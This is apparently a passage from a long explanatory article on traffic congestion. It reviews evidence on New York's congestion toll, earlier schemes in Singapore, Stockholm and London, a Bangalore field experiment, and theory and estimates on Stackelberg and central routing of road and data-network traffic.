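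αᵢ + γₜ + λᵢ · fₜ + noise

Here αᵢ is the city's usual level and γₜ is a change that all cities share. The factors fₜ are influences such as weather or the economy, and λᵢ measures how strongly each one affects the city. The researchers use data from before the toll to estimate how New York's traffic moves with traffic elsewhere. They then predict New York's speeds after January 2025 from speeds in the other cities, and the gap between actual and predicted speed is the estimated effect of the toll. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, compared New York with Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore.

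The toll raised speeds in the zone by 15 percent in the first four months and by 10 percent after that, or 11 percent overall. Cook and colleagues suggest that some drivers returned after learning that the roads were faster. When a city builds new roads, returning drivers can use up the entire gain, but a toll keeps deterring some of them. Speeds rose most in the afternoon, when traffic had been slowest, and the increase continued into the evening after the charge dropped. The longest delays also became rarer.

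To measure effects outside the zone, the researchers calculated the share of drivers on each stretch of road who, before the toll began, also crossed the zone on the same trip.

| Roads or trips | Increase in speed |
|---|---|
| Roads in the zone | 11% |
| Roads outside, where 80–100% of drivers also crossed the zone | 6.4% |
| Highways and main roads outside, where 0–20% did | 1–1.5% |
| Trips into the zone | 3.7% |
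| Trips within the zone | 4% |
| Trips out of the zone | 6.2% |
| Trips wholly outside the zone | 0.4–1.9% |

Speeds rose 6.4 percent on the most exposed approach roads, such as the Lincoln and Holland tunnels, and 11 percent in the zone. Traffic on the approach roads was faster to begin with, so its gain in miles per hour was larger.

Most economists in a survey before the launch were unsure whether traffic just outside the zone would increase. In Pigou's network, the free road runs beside the tolled one, so a toll moves drivers onto it. But many free roads around Manhattan lead to the tolled zone, so people who stop driving into the zone also stop using those roads. Cook and colleagues cite a study of London that found less traffic on free roads into the centre, and one of Milan that found more traffic on roads drivers could use to avoid the charge.

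Speeds on roads in the Bronx rose after New York introduced its toll, according to an estimate using data up to June 2025. An earlier estimate, covering only the first two months, had shown a 2.5 percent fall, which seemed to confirm fears that drivers would detour through poorer districts.

### Who gained

In *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, a 2025 draft of their study, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues add up the gains and losses of private car drivers on an average day, valuing an hour of travel time at $40.

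| | Trips that pay the toll | Trips that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million |
| Total time saved | 12,780 hours | 89,930 hours |
| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Value of the time saved | $0.5 million | $3.6 million |
| Tolls paid | $2.2 million | 0 |
| Net gain to drivers | −$1.7 million | $3.6 million |

Drivers who pay the toll are worse off on average, because they pay $7.90 (after credits) to save less than 3 minutes. They would break even only if they valued their time at $169 an hour. But there are a hundred unpriced trips for every priced one, so saving a few seconds on each unpriced trip adds up to more than that loss. Drivers as a group gain about $1.9 million a day, not counting the benefits of spending the toll revenue. In a later revision, Cook and colleagues put the gain at $14.3 million a week or more.

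The table leaves out people who stopped driving into the zone. Each of them loses at most the toll, since they could have paid it and had a faster trip than before. The MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release for the first anniversary, reports 27 million fewer entries in the first year, or about 74,000 a day. At $7.90 each, they would lose at most about $0.6 million a day, which leaves a clear gain.

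The 12-second saving on unpriced trips is a bigger source of doubt. If the true saving were below about 6 seconds, private car drivers as a group would lose, and an error of that size is easy to make when the estimated change in speed is around 1 percent. The calculation also assumes that people value many tiny savings at the same hourly rate as a few large ones. But it leaves out passengers in taxis and ride-hailing cars, who save almost 2 minutes on a trip into or within the zone for a charge of about $1 and gain about $0.1 million a day in total from these trips.

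Speeds rose by similar amounts in rich and poor neighbourhoods. Few drivers into the zone value their time highly enough to gain from the toll itself, so only a small group fits the familiar picture of the rich buying a faster trip. Users get no direct refund. The MTA collected $468 million in the first ten months for running costs and projects such as subway improvements (Spangler, 2026, *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air*). The effect on public transport users depends on how the MTA spends this money.

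### Why other measures give different answers

SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) compares the Google Maps estimate with two other measures of speed. Traffic in the zone was 4 percent faster in 2025 than before the toll, according to the state's figures, but the city's indicator of yellow taxi speed fell to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in the city's open records.

These two measures compare traffic at different times, while the Google Maps study compares actual traffic with an estimate for the same time without a toll. Suppose speeds would have fallen from 7 to 5.9 miles per hour without the toll. If the toll made traffic 11 percent faster, the speed would be 6.5, which is still slower than before the toll. If the state's figures and the Google Maps study covered the same roads and hours, together they would imply that speeds would have fallen by about 6 percent without the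 toll.

Manhattan's traffic was already slowing. Streetsblog NYC's *Midtown Traffic Slower Than Ever After Hochul’s Congestion Pricing Betrayal* (2024) reported that taxis and ride-hailing cars in the central business district averaged 6.8 miles per hour in June 2024, the slowest June on record. This figure comes from a different data series, so it is not a baseline for the 6.5. Mangrum and Molnar (2020) attribute most of the slowdown in Midtown since 2013 to ride-hailing. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* also cites cheaper petrol and the growth of home deliveries as causes.

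The measures also cover different vehicles. On weekdays from March to mid-September 2026, total entries were 3.4 percent below the same period of 2025. Cars, pickups and vans fell by 7 percent, but taxis and ride-hailing cars, which make up more than a third of entries, rose by 2 percent. Entry counts do not measure how far vehicles drive inside the zone. A taxi that enters once and carries passengers there all day adds far more traffic than a commuter who parks. Cook and colleagues cite an argument that the taxi and ride-hailing charges are too low, because a trip in one of these vehicles probably causes as much congestion as a trip by private car.

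*Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, October 2026) estimates that the toll reduced traffic in the zone by 42 percent, a much larger fall than the entry counts suggest. The study compares hourly vehicle counts in the zone with counts further north in Manhattan. It uses only three street segments in the zone, two of which are the two directions of the Williamsburg Bridge approach, and the result is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). When Prajapati repeated the analysis with a false start date a year earlier, it gave a fall of 64 percent, so changes in which sensors were working may explain much of the result. The average count fell by only 15 percent in the zone and rose by 4 percent further north. The analysis uses logarithms, which give a large percentage change in a quiet hour as much weight as one in a busy hour.

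Prajapati also reports 25 percent more traffic on a group of bridges and suggests that drivers were avoiding the toll. But the group includes both bridges to the Bronx and the Williamsburg Bridge approaches, which lie inside the toll zone, so the increase cannot show that drivers switched to free routes.

As a separate check, *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) compares ambulance trips just inside and just outside the toll zone's boundary at 60th Street. According to Hunters Point Ledger's *Congestion Pricing reduces EMS response times* (2026), ambulance travel times in the zone fell by 5 to 6 percent, and traffic near the boundary fell by 18 to 21 percent. Chikish and colleagues found little sign that the congestion had moved to adjacent areas. The fire department began requiring ambulances to use the nearest hospital at about the same time as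 the toll began, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of the two changes. Because the hospital rule applied on both sides of the boundary, comparing the two sides helps separate its effect from the toll's.

Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on shop and restaurant spending or on the number of visitors. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) questions comparing Manhattan with other cities, because their rush hours differ and their residents are not switching from cars to trains. Neighbouring parts of New York are also a poor comparison, since the toll affects them. The paper instead chooses comparison areas by how people move between them, and says that ignoring spillovers can make a gain for Manhattan's economy look like a loss, or the reverse. It also cites evidence that commuters switched to public transport and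 that people made fewer shopping trips.

Findings on air quality conflict. Spangler reports that the city's health department found no significant change in the first year, while Columbia Climate School's *Study Links NYC Congestion Pricing Policy to Cleaner Air In Lower Manhattan* (2026) describes a fall of about 13 percent in fine particles in the zone, relative to sites outside it.

### Singapore, Stockholm and London

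Singapore has charged for driving into its centre since 1975, at first with paper licences and since 1998 with electronic gantries. Tolls are higher in the rush hours, and according to the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, the authorities reset them every quarter to keep traffic at target speeds. Of these cities, Singapore comes closest to having tolls that vary with traffic. Prajapati's review of earlier research reports double-digit percentage reductions in traffic. It is harder to judge from speeds alone whether the effect lasted, because the authorities adjust the toll whenever speeds leave the target range.

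Singapore is replacing its gantry equipment with a satellite-based system. It began fitting vehicles with the necessary units in 2023 and planned to keep charging at fixed points at first. The technology could also be used to charge by distance, which would allow tolls on many more links.

Stockholm charges drivers who cross a ring around the inner city, with higher charges at rush hour. Traffic fell by about 20 percent during a 2006 trial, and Prajapati's review notes that the reduction lasted after the charge became permanent. *Congestion pricing reduces traffic and congestion* cites a study by Börjesson and colleagues that still found the reduction five years later. It also cites Jonas Eliasson's estimate, based on trial data, that the scheme's benefits to society would repay its cost in about four years. Public support rose from 36 percent before the launch to 66 percent a year later.

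London introduced a flat daily charge for driving in the centre in 2003, and traffic initially fell by a similar amount to Stockholm's. In 2008 Transport for London, the city's transport authority, reported that about a fifth fewer cars and other four-wheeled vehicles were entering the zone than before the charge. But congestion had returned to its old level, which the authority blamed mainly on roadworks. As in New York, a lasting fall in entries did not guarantee that traffic would stay faster than before.

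### A field experiment in Bangalore

City toll schemes change many things at once, so it is hard to tell how individual drivers respond. *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing* (Kreindler, 2024) reports an experiment on this with 497 commuters in Bangalore, India. A smartphone app recorded their trips, and Kreindler deducted charges from a prepaid account. One charge depended on the departure time and was highest in the rush hour. The other was a flat fee for driving through a circular area on the commuter's usual route, which commuters could avoid by taking a slower detour.

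Commuters responded to both charges. Under the rush-hour charge, those who travelled before the morning peak left 3 to 4 minutes earlier on average. Under the route charge, participants chose the free detour 27 percentage points more often, and some kept using it after the experiment ended. Neither charge changed the number of trips, but participants also paid on days when they stayed at home, so they had no reason to cancel a trip. The experiment therefore tests changes in departure time and route, on which New York's all-day charge provides little evidence.

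The route charge comes closest to the choice in Pigou's network, between a fast road with a toll and a slow road without one. Drivers' responses support the assumption that they weigh travel time against tolls, but also show that it is hard to guess how much they will pay to save time. Kreindler estimates that participants valued an hour of driving at 595 rupees (about $9), well above their average hourly wage. One reason is that they overestimated how much slower the detour was. An authority that inferred toll sensitivity from wages, as Fujishima suggests, would have set the tolls too low for these drivers.

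Because 497 people cannot change a city's traffic, Kreindler simulated what would happen if everyone faced the best charges for each departure time. The average trip would take 35.0 minutes instead of 37.5. But some people would have to travel at less convenient times, so the net gain would be only 8.9 rupees per trip with all the revenue returned. That is the value of about 54 seconds of driving. By contrast, the ideal toll in the standard bottleneck model halves the total cost to society.

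The gain is small partly because commuters are not very flexible. They dislike arriving an hour early 90 percent as much as an hour of driving, whereas commuters in the earlier bridge example disliked it half as much as an hour in the queue. But even if they disliked arriving early only a quarter as much as they do, the gain would be just 57 percent larger.

The shape of the latency function matters more. Using about 140,000 trips, Kreindler found that travel time in Bangalore rises linearly with traffic, even at the busiest times and on major roads. On a road with latency t + axᵝ, where x is the amount of traffic, the delay a driver causes others is proportional to xᵝ. If traffic is 10 percent lighter half an hour before the peak, a driver who travels then causes 10 percent less delay to others when β = 1, but 34 percent less when β = 4. Moving commuters by a few minutes therefore achieves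 little in Bangalore. With β = 1.5 instead of 1, the simulated gain would be almost five times as large.

Cook and colleagues infer a steeper curve for New York. In the 2025 version, they fit a latency function to six entrances to the zone, using cars per mile of road rather than cars per hour. In this function, travel time stays constant up to a critical density and then rises with a power of the excess. In the afternoon, speeds doubled in the Lincoln Tunnel, rose by more than half on the Queensboro Bridge and by a quarter in the Holland Tunnel, and did not change on the Manhattan Bridge. Density fell by about as much in the Holland Tunnel as on the Queensboro Bridge, but speeds rose by 5 miles per hour more on the bridge because it had been on a steeper part of its curve.

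A rough calculation for the whole zone supports the same conclusion. Traffic there averages a little under 15 miles per hour even at 3 a.m., so at the earlier daytime average of 8.2, congestion caused almost half of travel time. If traffic fell by 11 percent, as entries did, an 11 percent increase in speed implies a power of about 2. If traffic fell by only half as much, because taxis and delivery vans kept circulating, the power is about 4, the same as in the standard BPR function.

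The two sets of estimates are not fully comparable. Kreindler used the regular swings between busy and quiet hours to isolate the effect of traffic on travel time across a whole city. Cook and colleagues could not observe density directly, so they inferred it from the number of Google Maps trips on a few crowded entrances. Kreindler's model, which found small gains, also mainly moves trips to other times, whereas New York's toll reduced the number of trips. But the gains stayed small for plausible responses when he let commuters cancel trips or switch to public transport, so the linear latency function is still the more likely reason for the difference.

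## What can a manager achieve by routing only part of the traffic?

A network manager may be able to route some of the traffic even if it cannot charge the rest. For example, an internet provider decides how its own packets travel, and a ride-hailing company can tell its drivers which way to go. The manager routes its share of the traffic first, and the remaining users then choose their own fastest routes. This is called Stackelberg routing, after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

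In Pigou's network, selfish users take the narrow road as long as it is faster, so the manager sends its own traffic down the wide road. If the manager controls half of the traffic, the other half takes the narrow road and total latency is 3/4, which is the optimum. If it controls a quarter, total latency is 1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 3/4 = 0.8125, so the manager achieves three-quarters of the possible saving.

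Nobody pays anything, but at the optimum the managed users save no time and travel for twice as long as the others. On the two BPR roads with 7,000 travellers, each managed user's trip would take a little over a minute longer than at the user equilibrium.

### How much traffic a manager needs

A manager with a small share of the traffic may achieve nothing. On the two BPR roads, 3,376 travellers choose the slower road without a manager. If the manager sends 2,000 people there, 2,000 fewer selfish travellers choose it, and trip times stay the same. The manager has an effect only once it controls more than 48 percent of the traffic, and it reaches the optimum at 59 percent. *The price of Optimum in Stackelberg games* (Kaporis, Politopoulou and Spirakis, 2005) proves that, on parallel roads in general, a manager changes nothing if it puts no more traffic on any road than that road carries at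 the user equilibrium.

*Achieving Network Optima Using Stackelberg Routing Strategies* (Korilis, Lazar and Orda, 1997) examines when a manager can enforce the optimum on parallel links with the queueing latency 1/(u − x). The manager shares the links with large users, each of whom minimises the total latency of its own traffic. The paper gives a threshold for how much traffic the manager must control to enforce the optimum. This threshold never falls as the number of users grows.

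Two links with capacities 4 and 1 show how the threshold behaves. If n users of equal size and the manager together send R units of traffic, where R is more than 2, the manager needs the smaller of

(n − 1)(5 − R)/6 and (R − 2)/3

units. The table gives this as a share of all traffic.

| Total traffic | 2 users | 5 users | Very many small users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (60% of capacity) | 11% | 11% | 11% |
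| 4.0 (80%) | 4% | 17% | 17% |
| 4.5 (90%) | 2% | 7% | 19% |
| 4.9 (98%) | 0.3% | 1.4% | 20% |

When the links are almost full, a large user delays its own traffic so much that it divides this traffic nearly as the optimum requires, so the manager has little to correct. Small users ignore the delay they cause and all take the faster link, so the manager has to supply all the traffic on the slower one. To choose its own routing, the manager must know each link's capacity and how much traffic each large user sends.

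Korilis and colleagues conjectured that a manager could never enforce the optimum against infinitely many users. Kaporis and colleagues disproved this with an algorithm that finds the smallest sufficient share on any set of parallel links:

1. Compute the optimum and the user equilibrium.
2. Fill every link that selfish users would underuse with managed traffic, up to its optimal level.
3. Set those links and their traffic aside, and repeat with the rest until the equilibrium matches the optimum.

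In the paper's example, one unit of traffic uses five links with a total capacity of 1.74. The manager first sends a total of 0.36 units over three links, then 0.24 over a fourth, and leaves only the fastest link to selfish users. The manager therefore has to control 60 percent of the traffic to reach the optimum, which lowers total latency by only about 7 percent.

### Filling the slowest roads first

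A manager below the threshold has to choose the routes where its traffic helps most. Roughgarden proved that finding the best choice is NP-hard, even on parallel roads with linear latency functions. *Improved Results for Stackelberg Scheduling Strategies* (Anil Kumar and Marathe, 2001) gives an efficient method for parallel roads that comes as close to the best choice as desired.

Roughgarden also proposed a simple rule called largest latency first. The manager computes the optimal routing and ranks the roads by their latency under it. The manager then fills the slowest road up to its optimal level, then the next slowest, until the manager's traffic runs out. On parallel roads, this rule keeps the price of anarchy at or below 1/α when the manager controls a share α of the traffic, whatever the latency functions.

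Swamy gives a short proof in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*. Let G be the latency, at the optimum, of the fastest road on which the manager puts traffic. Selfish users never travel for longer than G. If they did, every road the manager had not filled would be slower than at the optimum and so carry more than its optimal traffic. The filled roads carry at least their optimal traffic, so the total would exceed the traffic that exists. The selfish users make up 1 − α of the traffic, so they add at most (1 − α)G to the total latency. The managed traffic accounts for at least αG of the optimal total latency C, so G is at most C/α and the selfish users add at most (1 − α)C/α. The managed traffic adds at most C, which brings the total to at most C/α.

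Some kinds of latency function have better guarantees. Roughgarden proved a limit of 4/(3 + α) for linear functions. Swamy showed that if the price of anarchy without a manager is at most ρ, largest latency first reduces it to at most α + (1 − α)ρ. The table applies these formulas to parallel roads.

| Managed share | Any latency function | Polynomials of degree 4 (such as BPR) | Linear functions |
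|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.86 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.07 |

These are worst cases, and a manager that routes a small share of the traffic can do much better when a road's latency rises steeply with traffic. If the latency of Pigou's narrow road is x¹⁰, sending 10 percent of the traffic down the wide road lowers the price of anarchy from 3.51 to 1.45.

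### Where partial control fails

In Braess's network with the connecting link, a manager must control all of the traffic to reach the optimum, because any selfish user would take the route across the link. A manager who controls half the traffic does best to split it evenly between the two original routes. Total latency is then 1.625, compared with 2 without a manager and 1.5 with a toll on the connecting link.

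Far worse cases exist. In *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010) proved that a manager with a fixed share of the traffic cannot always keep the price of anarchy below a limit that depends only on that share, which answered a question Roughgarden had asked.

The network has one long road made of k links in a row, and through traffic has to use all of them. Each link also has local users, who can take either that link or a side street that always takes 1 unit of time. If all the local users take side streets, the links carry only through traffic and take no time. A link takes 1 unit if all its local users choose it. Selfish local users gain by switching to their link as long as it is faster than the side street, and each one who switches slows down all the through traffic.

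Suppose the manager controls half of the traffic, and a quarter of all traffic is through traffic while the rest is local. The manager can then keep at most two-thirds of the local users on the side streets, and the delays on the long road still add up to about k/3. With 90 links, a through trip takes about 30 units of time, and total latency is at least ten times the optimum. This ratio grows without limit as links are added. For any other share below 100 percent, Bonifaci and colleagues adjust the amounts of traffic so that the manager again controls too few local users. They also extend the result to networks with a single origin and destination.

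A toll of 1 on each link would keep the local users on their side streets, but every through driver would pay k in tolls unless the authority returned the money.

The construction needs a long network. Bonifaci and colleagues prove that in a network with one origin, one destination, n nodes and m links, largest latency first keeps the price of anarchy at or below (n − 1)(m + 1/α). This limit is loose (it is 21 for Braess's network with half the traffic managed), but it rules out arbitrarily bad results on a small network. Swamy proves a limit of 1 + 1/α, regardless of size, for networks built only by joining parts end to end or side by side.

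The steepness of the latency functions also matters. If they are linear, partial control improves on the limit of 4/3 even in large networks with many origins and destinations. A manager can spread its traffic over all routes in the same proportions as the optimum. With half the traffic, this guarantees a price of anarchy of at most 1.28, according to Swamy's formula. In Pigou's network, a manager with a quarter of the traffic would only reduce the average travel time to 0.89 instead of 0.8125, because it wastes half of its traffic on the narrow road. But Bonifaci and colleagues show that for linear functions this rule is always within 12 percent of the best strategy.

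For arbitrary latency functions, they also generalise Roughgarden and Tardos's comparison with twice as much traffic. If the manager aims at the optimum for a larger amount of traffic and scales it down to its own share, total latency is at most that of the best routing for

1 + √(1 − α)

times as much traffic. The factor is 2 without a manager, 1.5 with three-quarters of the traffic managed and 1 with full control. For router queues, extra capacity can make up for missing control. A provider that manages three-quarters of its traffic and expands every link by half does at least as well as one that routes everything over the old links.

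### How many drivers would have to comply

*Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (Sharon, Albert and colleagues, 2017) calculates the smallest share of compliant drivers needed to reach the optimum on six road networks. At the optimum, selfish drivers will stay only on routes that are the fastest for them, and the optimum uses only routes with the lowest marginal cost. The manager can therefore leave drivers to themselves only on routes that meet both conditions. A linear program finds the largest amount of selfish traffic that fits on these routes, and everyone else has to comply.

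| Network | Links | Fall in total latency at the optimum | Drivers who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 3.8% | 13% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 258 | 3.0% | 20% |
| Anaheim | 914 | 1.8% | 20% |
| Chicago (simplified) | 2,950 | 2.3% | 27% |
| Philadelphia | 40,003 | 3.4% | 50% |
| Chicago region | 39,018 | 5.1% | 53% |

Sharon and colleagues describe these shares as relatively small. But in the larger networks, which are closer to a real city, the manager must route about half of all drivers to save 3 to 5 percent of travel time. Larger networks use more routes at the optimum, while the number of routes that selfish drivers will accept grows more slowly.

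The program also picks the trips on which drivers comply, so the shares are minimums. Brown and Marden's extension of Pigou's network shows why it matters which drivers comply. The network has one unit of original users and half a unit of newcomers, who can take the narrow road or a detour of 3/2. Directing all the newcomers achieves nothing, because original users would fill any space they left on the narrow road. To reach the optimum, the manager has to direct all the original users, who make up two-thirds of the traffic. If drivers in a real city signed up at random, a manager might have too many on some trips and too few on others.

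### Fleets that serve themselves

A company that controls many vehicles has no obvious reason to minimise everyone's travel time. *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks* (Battifarano and Qian, 2023) therefore studies fleets that minimise the total travel time of their own vehicles. It suggests that ride-hailing companies and navigation services may already route vehicles partly with such goals in mind.

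In Pigou's network, a fleet with half of the traffic sends half of its vehicles down each road. Total latency is then 0.8125, the same as if a manager directed only a quarter of the traffic. The fleet's vehicles take 0.875 units on average, compared with 1 without coordination, so the fleet needs no outside payment to split them this way. It reaches the optimum only if it has all the traffic. Battifarano and Qian find that a fleet needs 33 percent of vehicles to produce the optimum in Sioux Falls and 83 percent in Pittsburgh. Sharon and colleagues' figure for compliant drivers in Sioux Falls is 13 percent.

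A small fleet, like a manager who routes little of the traffic, may have no effect. *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (2024) shows that, even with one origin and one destination, a fleet sometimes has to reach a minimum share of the traffic before it changes the price of anarchy.

With several origins and destinations, a small fleet can even make traffic worse. Battifarano and Qian give an example in which some of a fleet's vehicles can choose between two roads. The user equilibrium is already optimal, but most of the fleet's other vehicles are on the better road. To avoid delaying them, the fleet sends the vehicles that have a choice down the other road, where they mainly delay other people's cars. The harm in this example is less than 0.01 percent of total latency.

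Self-driving cars might instead be altruistic, each choosing the route that adds least to total latency. Such a car behaves like a driver who pays marginal-cost tolls, and a human driver behaves like one who ignores them. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, prove that if latency functions are convex, the outcome is the same whether the altruistic cars choose their own routes or a planner routes them all at the same time as human drivers choose theirs. They also give conditions under which altruistic cars lower total latency, raise it or leave it unchanged.

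Altruistic newcomers can worsen congestion in the network with the detour, because they leave the narrow road just as toll-paying ones do. A Stackelberg manager would foresee this and leave the newcomers on the narrow road. Because it moves first, it can always avoid doing harm by routing its share of the traffic as in the user equilibrium. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) identifies some networks, built by joining parts end to end or side by side, on which altruistic cars are sure not to worsen congestion.

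Slight altruism in all users can do more to limit delay than complete altruism in some. Bonifaci and colleagues cite a result by Chen and Kempe that if all users give the same weight β to other people's delay, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β on any network. If even a small fixed share of users is entirely selfish, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

### Combining partial control with tolls

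Tolls can make up for a manager controlling too little of the traffic, and a manager can reduce the tolls needed. Suppose again that Pigou's narrow road has latency x¹⁰. Without a manager, the optimal toll on that road is 0.91, more than three times the average travel time. If a manager controls the users who should take the wide road, about a fifth of the traffic, no toll is needed.

Swamy proves that routing part of the traffic can limit the tolls needed to produce the optimum on any network with one origin and one destination. If the manager first routes a share α of the traffic by largest latency first, no one has to be charged more than 1/α times the average travel time at the optimum. If the manager routes a tenth of the traffic, for example, no one's toll need exceed ten times that average.

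An authority can also use tolls to change how a fleet is routed. If it sets a toll of 1/2 on Pigou's narrow road that applies only to fleet vehicles, a fleet with half of the traffic moves entirely to the wide road. This produces the optimum, and nobody pays the toll. But the fleet's average travel time rises from 0.875 to 1, so the company would have reason to object. *Leveraging ride-hailing services for social good* (Ke and Qian, 2023) studies a related combination, in which a ride-hailing company routes its fleet for its own benefit while prices serve the whole system.

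Sharon and colleagues suggest using tolls to recruit compliant drivers. Drivers would receive a payment for joining, fit a GPS device and then pay a toll for each link they use. Their navigation system would suggest the route with the lowest sum of travel time and tolls. Everyone else would pay no tolls, which might avoid the public opposition that general road pricing meets.

### Who accepts the slower route

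Stackelberg routing without tolls needs no payments and no estimate of how much users value their time. The manager still needs to know the latency functions and the demand to compute the optimum, as it would to set a fixed toll. The manager also needs users who will stay on a slower route when they could switch to a faster one.

Taking turns helps only if the manager has more users than it needs on the wide road. If half of the users in Pigou's network enrol, they must all take the wide road every day. If three-quarters enrol, each can use the narrow road one day in three, and their average travel time is 0.83. If everyone enrols, it is 0.75. But however many enrol, a single user who drops out can take the narrow road every day, with a travel time of 1/2. If the narrow road has a toll of 1/2 instead, users have nothing to gain by switching roads.

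Most work on Stackelberg routing assumes that compliant travellers stay compliant. *TASR* (2024) argues that people who repeatedly get slower routes than selfish travellers lose trust and eventually opt out, and it proposes a routing algorithm that accounts for trust. *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* (2026) adds that many drivers disregard route information out of habit or because they prefer other routes, but it also notes that democratic societies have repeatedly rejected tolls as unfair or unnecessary.

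Occasional disobedience raises total latency only slightly. If a manager in Pigou's network directs half of the users to the wide road and a fifth of that half take the narrow road instead, total latency is 0.76 rather than 0.75. But if users keep leaving the wide road, total latency climbs back towards 1. An internet provider avoids this problem when it routes packets inside its own network, because senders cannot choose those routes.

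## When does routing everything from the centre work, and what makes it fragile?

A manager who controls all the traffic can produce the system optimum directly, without tolls or refunds. The gain on real roads would depend on how far their traffic is from the optimum. Evidence on the risks comes mainly from private data networks, where companies have routed traffic centrally for more than a decade.

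### How much cities could gain

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, computed the user equilibrium and the system optimum on the main roads of Boston, London and New York. In Boston, they sent all the traffic from Harvard Square to Boston Common over a network of 246 links. The price of anarchy peaked at 1.30 in Boston, at 10,000 vehicles an hour, at 1.24 in London and at 1.28 in New York. Each figure is for traffic between one origin and one destination on otherwise empty roads, and uses a latency function that rises with the tenth power of traffic instead of the usual fourth.

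Youn and colleagues also found Braess's paradox in all three cities. Closing any one of six links in Boston, seven in London or 12 in New York would speed up selfish drivers. A manager who routes everyone could keep these links open and might make good use of them.

*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) notes that in all three cities, the price of anarchy is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates as traffic grows and then returns to 1. Pigou's network behaves similarly. With up to half a unit of traffic, both selfish users and the manager put everyone on the narrow road. The ratio peaks at 4/3 with one unit. For R units, where R is more than 1, it is R/(R − 1/4), which is 1.14 for 2 units and 1.03 for 10. A low price of anarchy can therefore mean that the roads are too full for better routing to help much. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) describes an exception to this pattern, in which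 the ratio on a set of parallel roads stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

In a whole city, many trips overlap. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González (2016) estimated these trips from at least three weeks of mobile phone records per city, which show roughly where people live and work. They scaled the trips up with census data, put them on road maps for the morning peak, and computed both flows. The table shows average travel times in minutes.

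| City | Empty roads | User equilibrium | System optimum | Price of anarchy | Share of congestion delay due to selfish routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 1.08 | 18% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 1.08 | 21% |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.05 | 16% |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 1.07 | 27% |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.06 | 28% |

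Perfect routing would save 1.1 to 2.6 minutes per trip. Çolak and colleagues point out that this is less than the normal variation from weather or traffic lights, so most drivers would not notice it. At least 70 percent of the delay would remain, because it comes from the number of cars rather than their routes. The model's travel times are mostly longer than an online map service's, which may mean that real traffic is already somewhat better than the user equilibrium.

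Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, measured real trips instead of modelling them. In Singapore, 15,875 students carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds. Their morning trips took 1.34 times as long as Google's estimates for light traffic, or 1.86 times as long for those who went by car. No routing can make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so the price of anarchy cannot exceed this ratio. But the limit is loose, especially for cars. In the table, Rio's ratio is 1.68 but its price of anarchy is only 1.08. An earlier version of the Singapore study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22.

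Monnot and colleagues also compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time and by the same means of transport. The slower students took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest in their group. If slow routes caused most of this gap, good directions could save people more time than the optimum would, and people would follow them willingly. However, the same student was always the fastest in only about half of the groups observed on several days, so much of the gap may be luck.

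Estimates can differ widely even for one region. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) inferred demand and drivers' preferences from traffic data for Eastern Massachusetts. According to Monnot and colleagues, the study's average price of anarchy is about 1.5, so optimal routing would cut travel time by a third. Sharon and colleagues' figure for a road network in the same region was 3 percent. The 1.5 figure is an outlier among estimates with realistic trips. In the eight networks that Harks and colleagues tested, selfish routing was 0.8 to 9.4 percent above the optimum.

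### Networks with a single owner

Central routing has achieved much larger gains on private data networks. Operators of such networks typically use an average of only 30 to 40 percent of their links' capacity, so that the rest can absorb the traffic when a link fails. *B4* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) reports that central routing let Google raise this to 70 percent on B4, the network connecting its data centres around the world, with many links close to 100 percent.

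Several features of B4 make this possible. Google owns the applications and servers as well as the network, so it can make a program send less. Most of the traffic is bulk copies between data centres, which can slow down when a link fails. B4 also had only a few dozen sites, which made central control feasible. Jain and colleagues caution that their approach does not suit every network. *Achieving High Utilization with Software-Driven WAN* (Hong, Kandula and colleagues, 2013) describes Microsoft's SWAN, which also controls when and how much each service sends.

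Operators of these networks usually have goals other than minimising total latency, such as maximising the traffic carried, sharing capacity fairly or keeping the load on the busiest link as low as possible. Microsoft sends its most important traffic, about half of the total, along low-latency routes and spreads the rest to avoid overloading any link. With goals like these and fixed link capacities, the manager can find the best routes by linear programming.

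Krishnaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized cloud wide-area network traffic engineering with BLASTSHIELD*, describe the steps that Microsoft's system repeats every three minutes, or sooner if a link fails:

1. Find out which links and routers are working.
2. Predict the traffic between each pair of places from recent measurements.
3. Divide the predicted traffic among the available routes.
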